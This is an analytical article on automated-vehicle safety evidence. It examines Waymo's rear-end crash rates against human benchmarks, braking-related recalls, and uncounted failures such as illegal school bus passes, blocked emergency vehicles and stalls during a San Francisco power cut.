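Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Kusano and colleagues excluded one case in which two human-driven vehicles collided while following a Waymo car. They excluded it because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so including it would have held Waymo to a stricter standard than human drivers. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves such crashes out of both rates, so the rates can't show whether automated cars cause more of them than human drivers do.

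Waymo says on the hub that its figures include the risk of another vehicle hitting a Waymo car that stops unexpectedly. But they have the same gap, because they leave out crashes in which a driver swerves around the stopped car and hits somebody else.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that beating this average does not by itself show that an automated car is acceptably safe. Waymo says the comparison is meant to show how its cars affect safety on today's roads, where those drivers are present. Nobody has reliable local figures for how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so Waymo compares its cars with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulation. It also cites research with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than newer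 human-driven vehicles.

A stricter benchmark would matter more for some crash types than for others. If attentive, sober drivers had half as many injury crashes of every type as in the current benchmark, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than they did overall, and 93% fewer at intersections. But the expected number of front-to-rear crashes would fall from 169 to about 85, slightly below Waymo's 88.

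## Does unusual driving get automated cars hit from behind?

People usually give one of two explanations for why other drivers rear-end automated cars. The first is that the driver behind was distracted or following too closely and would have hit any car in front. The second is that automated cars brake, hesitate or stop where local drivers would not, which surprises the driver behind.

If inattention were the whole cause, other drivers would rear-end automated cars about as often per mile as they rear-end human-driven cars on the same streets at the same hours. If driving style adds to the danger, they should rear-end automated cars more often. The share of a fleet's crashes that come from behind isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because that share also rises when the fleet avoids other kinds of crash, as Waymo's does.

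Even a crash rate shows only the net effect. Suppose other drivers would hit 100 human-driven cars from behind over a given distance. Over the same distance, an automated fleet that brakes early and smoothly might prevent half of those crashes but cause 20 new ones by stopping in odd places. Its total of 70 would be lower than the human figure, but the odd stops would still be a hazard worth fixing.

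### Early crashes in California

The belief that automated cars' driving gets them hit from behind comes largely from California's test reports. Some early research found that test cars had more rear-end crashes in automated mode than with a human driving, but *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* notes that this research did not specify which vehicle hit the other. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) counted only crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car from behind. These made up 73% of the crashes in automated mode between October 2014 and March 2020, and happened 17.2 times per million miles.

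For comparison with human drivers, Goodall used a study of more than 3,500 volunteers whose cars carried cameras and sensors, which recorded even slight bumps that drivers rarely report. Other vehicles hit the volunteers from behind 3.6 times per million miles. The automated cars' rate was nearly five times as high, but much of the difference may come from where they drove. Waymo tested mainly in business and industrial areas around Mountain View and had a rate of 10.4. The volunteers' rate in such areas was 7.6, and chance could explain the difference. Cruise tested mostly in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6. The volunteers' rate in urban areas was 6.6, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 16.0, so chance is a poor explanation for Cruise's higher rate. But few places are as dense as downtown San Francisco, and Goodall could not rule out that this density accounted for Cruise's rate.

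Goodall also separated crashes into stopped cars from crashes into moving ones. The automated cars differed from the volunteers mainly when stopped, so Goodall suspected that where and when they stopped mattered more than how sharply they slowed down. But that result combines Waymo, whose cars had stopped in 79% of their crashes, with Cruise, whose cars had stopped in only 30%. Multiplying these shares by each company's crash rate gives a rough stopped-car rate for each.

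| Hits from behind per million miles | While stopped | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo test cars | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Cruise test cars | 13 | 31 |
| Human volunteers, business and industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Human volunteers, urban areas | 0 | 6.9 |

Goodall's suspicion fits Waymo, whose moving cars were hit from behind less often than the volunteers' cars. It fits Cruise much less well, because most of its crashes happened while the car was moving, when sharp braking is a plausible cause.

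The figures for stopped cars also count together cars hit half a second after braking hard for a yellow light and cars that had waited at a red light for 20 seconds. Goodall had no figures for how often human drivers get hit at stop signs or when turning right on red, where a full stop is most likely to surprise the driver behind.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared supervised automated test cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. The test cars had 15.7 crashes of all kinds per million miles, and the Uber drivers had 15.5. Rear-end crashes made up 29% of the test cars' total and 27% of the Uber drivers'. The comparison is uncertain because the reports left out the type of collision for 42% of the test cars' crashes, and Uber drivers may not have told the company about every minor collision. The Uber figures also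 don't separate drivers who hit someone from drivers who got hit.

### The insurance institute's comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a more direct comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They began with 1,692 federal reports of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, and others described events that happened off public roads, involved cars under manual control or were not really crashes. Removing these left 736 crashes. They read the companies' narratives and recorded the type of crash and which vehicle struck the other. Two of the three had to agree on each crash, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

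To compare these crashes with police records, the researchers had to decide which ones the police would normally have heard about. They asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police", leaving aside the sensors and the company name on the car. Repair costs would have been misleading, since a light bump can ruin an expensive sensor. A crash always counted if an airbag deployed, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was usually not enough. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and included both groups to avoid understating the automated cars' crash rate.

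Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. The table shows only two-vehicle rear-end crashes. The expected numbers are the human rate multiplied by Waymo's mileage.

| | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate relative to humans | 95% interval |
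|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |

Waymo's cars clearly hit the vehicle ahead much less often than human drivers do. The best estimate is that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, but this is less certain because the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. If the comparison is fair, Waymo's cars are very unlikely to be hit from behind much more often than human-driven ones.

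The comparison between Waymo and human drivers may not be entirely fair. Almost half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Impacts on such roads tend to be gentler, so people report fewer of them to the police. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark (41% against 27%). If that reflects more night driving, its cars may have had less traffic behind them. Both differences could make Waymo look better for reasons unrelated to how its cars drive. But the human figures cover whole urban regions, including quiet suburbs where Waymo did not operate. Goodall's figures suggest that rear-end crashes are much rarer in residential areas, so including those suburbs would make Waymo look worse.

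The result also depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. They judged 308 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars too minor to count. About 110 of these were front-to-rear crashes, if the share was the same as in the whole sample. Nine more hits from behind would have brought Waymo level with human drivers, so misjudging fewer than one in ten of the 110 could have removed the apparent advantage. The companies noted some police involvement in 16% of the crashes judged not reportable, which shows that the judgement was difficult. The researchers could equally have counted too many crashes, because 39 of the 64 they included were only "maybe" reportable.

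### Minor bumps

Crashes into a hesitant car tend to be minor. Teoh and colleagues, whose sample covered all companies, judged 209 of its 262 front-to-rear crashes too minor to report to the police. Waymo's cars could therefore be hit from behind less often than human drivers in serious crashes but more often in minor ones.

The same data put a rough upper limit on how common those bumps can be. If all 262 front-to-rear crashes, including those of Cruise, Zoox and supervised test cars, had been hits on driverless Waymo cars, Waymo's rate would still be 5.2 per million miles, less than a third of the rate Goodall found for test cars. Waymo's 19 more serious front-to-rear crashes and the estimated 110 minor ones amount to a rate of about 2.6 per million miles. The volunteers in Goodall's comparison had a rate of 3.6 overall and 7.6 in business and industrial areas.

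This makes it unlikely that other drivers bump Waymo's driverless cars several times as often as human-driven ones. The comparison is rough because the volunteers drove from 2012 to 2014 and sensors in their cars detected the crashes, whereas Waymo reports its own. Since June 2025, companies have been able to leave the cheapest of these crashes out of their federal reports, so nobody can repeat the calculation with newer data.

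### Estimating exposure without mileage

For companies that don't publish mileage, Jang used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a group of vehicles drives from how often other vehicles hit it. The reasoning is that a careless driver hits whoever happens to be in front, so if 5% of struck vehicles are taxis, taxis probably make up about 5% of the traffic. Dividing the number of times a group's vehicles hit other vehicles by the number of times they get hit therefore measures how prone they are to hitting others.

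Jang's ratio for driverless cars was 0.121, compared with 1 for human drivers, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Without Waymo, the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45 because the other companies provide so little data.

The method assumes the inattention explanation is true, so it can't be used to test that explanation. If an automated car's driving style makes others more likely to hit it, the method counts the extra crashes as extra driving. The illustrative fleets below all travel the same distance.

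| Fleet | Hits the vehicle ahead | Gets hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Automated cars that others hit as often as human-driven ones | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Automated cars that brake abruptly | 10 | 80 | 0.125 |
| Automated cars that are easy to follow | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

The method divides how often a fleet hits others, relative to human drivers, by how often it gets hit, relative to human drivers. All three automated fleets hit the vehicle ahead a quarter as often as humans do. The fleet that brakes abruptly has the most crashes but the best (lowest) ratio, and the fleet that is easiest for other drivers to follow has the worst.

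Even so, driving style could not plausibly explain all of Jang's result. If driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead as often as human drivers do, other drivers would have to be hitting them about eight times as often as they hit one another. Teoh and colleagues found nothing close to that for Waymo, whose crashes dominate the data. Their figures can also be used to check the method against real mileage. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead in 2 crashes and were hit from behind in 13, a ratio of 0.15, but per mile they hit the vehicle ahead only 0.09 times as often as human drivers did. Here the method slightly overstates how often Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead, because other drivers seem to hit them less often than average. This check is very rough, since Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead only twice.

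Jang recognised that abrupt braking could distort the ratio, and looked for signs of this by checking whether the cars were stationary at impact. In other types of crash, automated cars were stationary far more often than human-driven vehicles in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, for example, 65% of automated cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles. In rear-end crashes, the shares were 52% and 65%. Because automated cars were not unusually likely to be stationary in rear-end crashes, Jang concluded that the data did not show this distortion.

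That is a weak test of abrupt braking. A car that brakes too hard may get hit while it is still slowing down, which would lower the stationary share, but the share can also fall because fewer stationary cars are hit. Suppose other drivers hit 65 stationary and 35 moving human-driven cars over some distance. If they hit 65 stationary and 60 moving automated cars over the same distance, 52% of those automated cars would be stationary, as Jang found. That would be 25% more hits than for human-driven cars, and abrupt braking could be the reason. But 38 stationary and 35 moving automated cars would also give 52%, with 27% fewer hits than for human-driven cars.

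### Who describes the crash

Jang also found that companies' narratives can mislead readers about which vehicle hit which. Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the narratives, with instructions to consider only how the vehicles made contact and to ignore fault. In 26 crashes, the separate record of where the vehicles were damaged showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to how operators frame the events, and calculated the ratio from the damage records instead.

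Teoh and colleagues read and coded the same kind of narrative themselves. People may be better than the model at seeing past a company's wording, but the researchers did not check their coding against the damage records. In a simple rear-end crash, it is usually obvious who hit whom but much harder to tell whether the automated car had a good reason to brake, and damage records don't show that.

### What the cars were doing

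*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review by the newsletter Understanding AI, covers 78 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026, all of which caused an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

| What the Waymo car was doing | Hits from behind |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
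| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Half of these crashes happened at traffic lights or stop signs, where drivers should most expect a car to stop. Inattention is the natural explanation when the car had been waiting at a red light. But a local driver might expect a car to roll through a stop sign, and the category doesn't show whether a light had only just changed. Surprise is a more likely explanation for the crashes into the ten cars that were yielding or picking up or dropping off a passenger. One of the six crashes into yielding cars was fatal. A motorcyclist ran into a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot, and was thrown into the path of another car.

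The reviewers suspected that two Waymo cars had braked without good reason. One stopped after detecting an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. The other started to move, then stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo did not explain why. They also thought that a third car's sudden braking for a dog might have surprised the driver behind it. The reviewers concluded that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious.

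The clearest example was an induced crash, in which nothing touched the Waymo car. A routing error had sent the car, which was not cleared for freeways, onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles passed it safely. More than two minutes after it stopped, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below.

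The earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, covered 45 serious crashes between February and August 2025. Another vehicle rear-ended a stationary Waymo car in 19 of them and a moving one in 7. Five of the moving cars were approaching an intersection at less than 3 mph. Creeping forward like this could be normal caution or hesitation that misleads the driver behind, and the crash narratives don't show which. The review also describes a Waymo car that braked suddenly for a cat, after which several cars ran into it and one another.

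Waymo's own early account, by Schwall and colleagues, gives more detail about turns. It describes 15 actual or simulated hits from behind around Phoenix. Four happened while the Waymo car was stopped or nearly stopped in a right turn, waiting for cross traffic. In a simulated left turn, the Waymo car braked almost to a standstill inside the intersection, and the vehicle behind hit it at 16 mph. The researchers attributed these five to an inadequate response by the following drivers, which could result from surprise as well as inattention.

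### Evidence about braking

Regulators have confirmed that unnecessary braking contributed to some crashes. NHTSA investigated Cruise after reports of inappropriately hard braking, and collected data on 7,632 hard-braking events, whether or not the braking was justified. When it closed the case, NHTSA (2024) said that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, 4 of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Cruise recalled the software because it could mispredict the path of a vehicle close behind and brake unexpectedly, endangering that vehicle.

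Zoox had a similar problem. NHTSA (2025) found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), this could happen when, for example, a motorcyclist came up fast from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk.

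These cases show that driving style can help cause a crash from behind, but not how often it does. About one in 760 of Cruise's hard-braking events led to a crash that NHTSA linked to the car's behaviour. Some of the other hard braking was probably necessary, and in many events there may have been nobody close behind. Both companies changed their software and showed NHTSA that the hard braking had become less common or stopped. NHTSA didn't state in its closing summaries whether other drivers then hit the cars less often, which would have been a more direct test.

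Studies of braking that use larger datasets are harder to interpret. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) reports that crashes in autonomous mode had 49% higher odds of being rear-end collisions when the test car was slowing down. The researchers suggest that following drivers could not react in time to sudden braking. But slowing down makes a rear-end crash more likely for any car, and a study limited to crashes leaves out the times the car slowed down safely.

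Research on near misses suggests that companies' driving styles differ. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) measured how hard vehicles would have had to brake to avoid each other at junctions without traffic lights. Encounters between Waymo cars and human drivers required about as much braking as those between two human drivers. Lyft's automated cars needed to brake harder when human drivers went first. The researchers think Waymo's more human-like style explains the difference, although they measured vehicles' movements and not what drivers expected.

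Waymo's cars also seem to respond gently when someone cuts in front of them. Alhuraish and colleagues found that they slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers. The Waymo figure is an average deceleration of about 0.3 m/s², far too little to surprise an attentive driver. But a median doesn't capture rare hard stops, which are the most likely to cause a crash.

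### Measurements that would settle it

The evidence on Waymo makes it unlikely that unusual driving greatly increases the total number of serious hits from behind. It could still have a smaller effect that smoother braking elsewhere offsets. Braking faults contributed to crashes at both Cruise and Zoox, but without mileage and a comparable crash rate for human drivers, nobody can say whether other drivers hit their driverless cars unusually often.

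More mileage would narrow the interval. If Waymo's rate stayed at 0.60 of the human rate over the 271.3 million miles it had driven by June 2026, there would be about 71 hits instead of 13, and the interval would shrink to roughly 0.48 to 0.76. That would establish a real reduction, if the human comparison is sound. But Teoh and colleagues say that reading every narrative is not sustainable as fleets grow, and a more precise overall rate still wouldn't show which manoeuvres lead to hits.

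To tell whether driving style or inattention causes these crashes, researchers would need to know how long the car had been stopped before the impact, how hard it had braked, how close the following vehicle was when the braking began, and when any traffic light had changed. They would also need these measurements for human-driven cars on the same streets, because a distracted driver can also hit a car that has only just stopped. If driving style matters, automated cars should be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars just after a yellow light, a full stop at a stop sign or a pause halfway through a turn, but not after waiting at a red light for some time. If inattention is the main cause, there should be no particular excess in those situations.

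A company could test this directly by giving half of its fleet software that drives more as locals do, for example at yellow lights or in turns. Waymo's rate is 0.26 serious hits per million miles. If the new software halved that rate, the cars using it would have about 13 crashes in 100 million miles, compared with 26 for the other half of the fleet over the same distance. That difference is barely enough to rule out chance, and at a combined four million miles a week, the test would take about a year. If minor bumps happen about ten times as often, counting them too could give an answer in about five weeks.

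## Failures that crash rates do not record

The federal reporting order covers only crashes, so it omits cases where a driverless car breaks a rule that other people depend on but hits no one. Several such failures became public through other sources in 2025 and 2026, and the best documented involve school buses.

### Passing stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Texas drivers must then stop and wait until the bus moves off, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Children who cross the road to or from the bus rely on drivers to stop, and many are too young to judge whether a car will.

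On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and continued along the left side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October, as it recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency thought there had very likely been earlier incidents, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

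The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin Independent School District in Texas to check the video from its own buses. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined. Texas has barred cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so local officials could do little more than issue tickets.

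Waymo explained in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), why its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for school buses. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Making room for a bus is appropriate in most traffic, but here it overrode the rule that cars must stay stopped to protect the children.

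Waymo changed the software to prioritize waiting for the bus and installed the new version on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December and reported no collisions.

The defect does not explain everything that Austin recorded. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, the earliest on 25 September. That leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 violations unexplained, unless some of them never led to a citation. Austin's count also starts in August, about a month before Waymo had widely deployed the new release. The recall concerns cars that were stopping or had stopped, but the district's transport director told School Transportation News that some did not stop at all (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

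### Violations after the software fix

Five of the 19 school bus violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. But Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, three days after the last of the 19 violations, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The violations therefore do not show whether the completed update worked.

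In Austin, at least, the update seems to have reduced violations without ending them. In early December the school district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two of its cars around them for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, according to the transport director. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January and had issued 25 tickets by early March. Six of those violations came in the 16 weeks after the update, or about 0.4 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before it. School holidays explain some of that drop, but probably not most of it.

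One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote agent's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. The car prompted a remote agent in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Until then, the car had followed the law that most of the drivers around it were ignoring. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the car waited, and a fifth followed the car past it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

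In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin most of the known violations came before the fix, so NHTSA presumably has many reports from elsewhere. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations according to Claims Journal, and nine according to Education Week (2026).

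The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The count covers roughly three months of the school year before the fix and about a year after it, and Waymo's weekly mileage had doubled by February. If there had been 30 incidents in the three months before and 40 in the twelve months after, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly number had fallen by two-thirds. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March, but schools were closed for part of that time.

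### Getting in the way of emergency services

Ambulance drivers choose their routes expecting other drivers to move aside. On 1 March 2026, after a gunman in downtown Austin had killed three people and injured 15, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the victims, and the ambulance driver had to find another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it to a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. Local emergency officials said the delay had no significant effect on patient care. The incident became widely known because an onlooker filmed it.

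The recovery was quick partly because Austin trains its emergency crews to deal with stopped driverless cars. Dallas was still working out its procedures at the time. But even in Austin, the recovery occupied a police officer during a mass shooting. Since the end of May 2026, Texas has required companies to submit a plan for how emergency crews should deal with their vehicles.

Police officers and road workers are also at risk, because they stand in or near traffic and depend on drivers to obey signals and closures. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice on the same day (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall was for cars not staying stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand, and the other was for cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo had already recalled its cars after several drove past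 ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways days before the November recalls, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the agency cited three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another that had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy. One report said the company had already deployed an update for the hand-signal problem.

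### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went out. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Drivers waiting at the junction expect the car at the front to go when its turn comes.

Waymo counted more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that its cars crossed successfully. Other Waymo cars stopped and turned on their hazard lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some stood in the middle of the junction, so other drivers had to swerve around them with no working traffic lights.

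In a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo said that its cars sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. So many cars did this at once that the requests piled up and some cars waited a long time for an answer. A human driver who is unsure at a dark junction delays the people behind her without making drivers across the city hesitate too. The Waymo cars shared software and remote staff, so one unusual event affected many of them together. Some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

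City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, as Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. If every stoppage had been a failed attempt to cross a dark junction, the cars would have failed in nearly one in five attempts (1,600 of 8,600). The true share is probably lower, since some cars must have been stuck behind others, and some may have crossed after a long wait. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the same car could have stalled more than once.

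The stopped cars held up emergency crews. At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine headed to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At a hearing in March, officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand.

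Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. This plausibly explains slow traffic, since human drivers also slow down without traffic lights, but not why a car would stand in the middle of a junction while its software waits for a reply. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then announced an update to help them cross dark junctions "more decisively", as Smart Cities Dive reported, and changes to its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews.

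### A lawful speed near a school

A car that keeps to the speed limit near a school may still be driving less carefully than people expect. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the SUV in front, into the Waymo car's path. The car braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

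These findings come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report that gives no probable cause. The NTSB found that the speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but that a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before that point. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to its model. This is good evidence that the car responded quickly. But the comparison presumably assumes the same starting speed, and a careful local driver might have been going more slowly before the girl appeared.

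On Waymo's approximate figures, a car going 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before it reached her. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the drop in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph is a drop of 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would stop a car that started at √253, or about 15.9 mph.

At 17 mph, the Waymo car was 8 mph below the posted limit, so its speed was lawful and, by that standard, cautious. Whether it matched local expectations depends on how people drive on that street during school drop-off. Drivers who know the school may expect a door to open and a child to run out of the queue. The car was going fast for that street if they usually pass the school at 10 mph, but slowly if they usually drive at 25. Neither federal agency has published drivers' usual speeds there, though a school surveillance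 camera that recorded the collision may also have recorded ordinary traffic.

In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA said it would investigate whether the Waymo car exercised "appropriate caution" given the time of day and the children nearby, which is a broader question than whether it obeyed the speed limit. NHTSA also noted that a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were close by.

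### Why rare events barely move a crash rate

The known school-bus violations do not add to Waymo's count of injury crashes, although the Santa Monica collision does. Even a serious injury at a school bus would raise that count, as implied by Waymo's hub, only from about 183 to 184, and the reduction from the human benchmark would still round to 82%.

Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, slightly less than Waymo's pace in early 2026, and passes stopped school buses illegally 100 times. Suppose also that one pass in 1,000 injures a child. The numbers of passes and injuries are invented, but the table's count of other injury crashes is based on Waymo's actual rate of 0.67 per million miles.

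| In one year | Before a fix | After a fix that halves the passes | Typical variation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children injured at buses | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| All injury crashes | 134.1 | 134.05 | 12 |
| Illegal passes | 100 | 50 | 10 |

Nobody could detect the danger of illegally passing school buses, or the effect of a fix, from the number of injury crashes, because that number varies far more by chance from year to year. With 0.5 injuries expected over five years, the fleet would have a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of injuring no child at a school bus in that time, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the passes were safe. The number of illegal passes would show the improvement within a year.

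Counting passes also has a weakness, because they are not equally dangerous. Driving on while a student is in the road is riskier than creeping past an empty pavement. Waymo also points out in its recall filing that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance kept working as they passed the buses. One injury in 1,000 passes may therefore be too pessimistic, but no one has enough data to give the right figure.

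### Where the other evidence comes from

Fixed cameras are valuable because they record every vehicle in the same way. In Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Assistant Police Chief Travis Pickford said that Austin's bus drivers had not told the district about Waymo cars. His staff found the violations only when they reviewed video from the cameras, which the district has on all 519 of its buses. A district without cameras could have had as many violations without knowing about any of them.

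Complaints capture even less. During the San Francisco power cut, the city's 311 line received 20 reports of Waymo cars obstructing traffic between 4:30 and about 10 pm, according to Lightsource. There were roughly 80 stoppages in Waymo's data for each complaint, although the two counts may not cover the same hours. Most people stuck behind a robotaxi apparently don't call the city. Complaints can still show where and when a problem began, and the first one came in shortly after the power went out.

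Austin keeps a public log of problems with self-driving cars. It had 230 entries from 2023 to early March 2026, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers. Police and fire dispatch records could add how long a car delayed a crew, which would be a better measure of harm than the number of obstructions. A delay to an ambulance might worsen a patient's injuries without appearing in any crash record.

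Both the company and the public can learn of a problem from citations. Pickford pointed out that Waymo paid each of the district's tickets on time, so it must have known what its cars were doing. Waymo's own monitoring had also detected a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses, and its engineers found the defect in October 2025 while investigating that rise. A company that can calculate such a rate could publish it, along with the number of stopped buses its cars encountered, so that outsiders could tell whether a fix had worked.

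Remote-assistance records can show why a car acted as it did. Without the recorded question and the agent's answer, the January case in Austin would have looked like another failure of the recalled software. Investigators can obtain these exchanges, but the public usually learns of one only when an agency describes it.

### Do visible failures get too much attention?

Robotaxis are easy to recognise, and people film them when they drive oddly. Human drivers also pass school buses and block ambulances, usually without making the news. Austin had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August by the time it had recorded 19 Waymo violations. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024, and the Texas Tribune counted fewer than two dozen crashes in Austin involving an automated vehicle in federal records. Waymo responded to criticism of the school-bus violations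 by saying that its cars had one-twelfth as many crashes injuring pedestrians as the human benchmark, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

These figures are a good reason not to judge a fleet by its most-watched videos, but they don't show how its cars compare with human drivers at school buses. In December 2025, Waymo said it believed its update had made them better than human drivers there, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Based on the citation figures, its cars would already have been better than average before the update if they made up more than about one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The district's transport director, however, put illegal passes at only a little over 7,000 a year, which would raise the threshold to roughly one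 in 130 if they were spread evenly over the school year. Neither Waymo nor the district has published the encounter counts needed to settle the matter.

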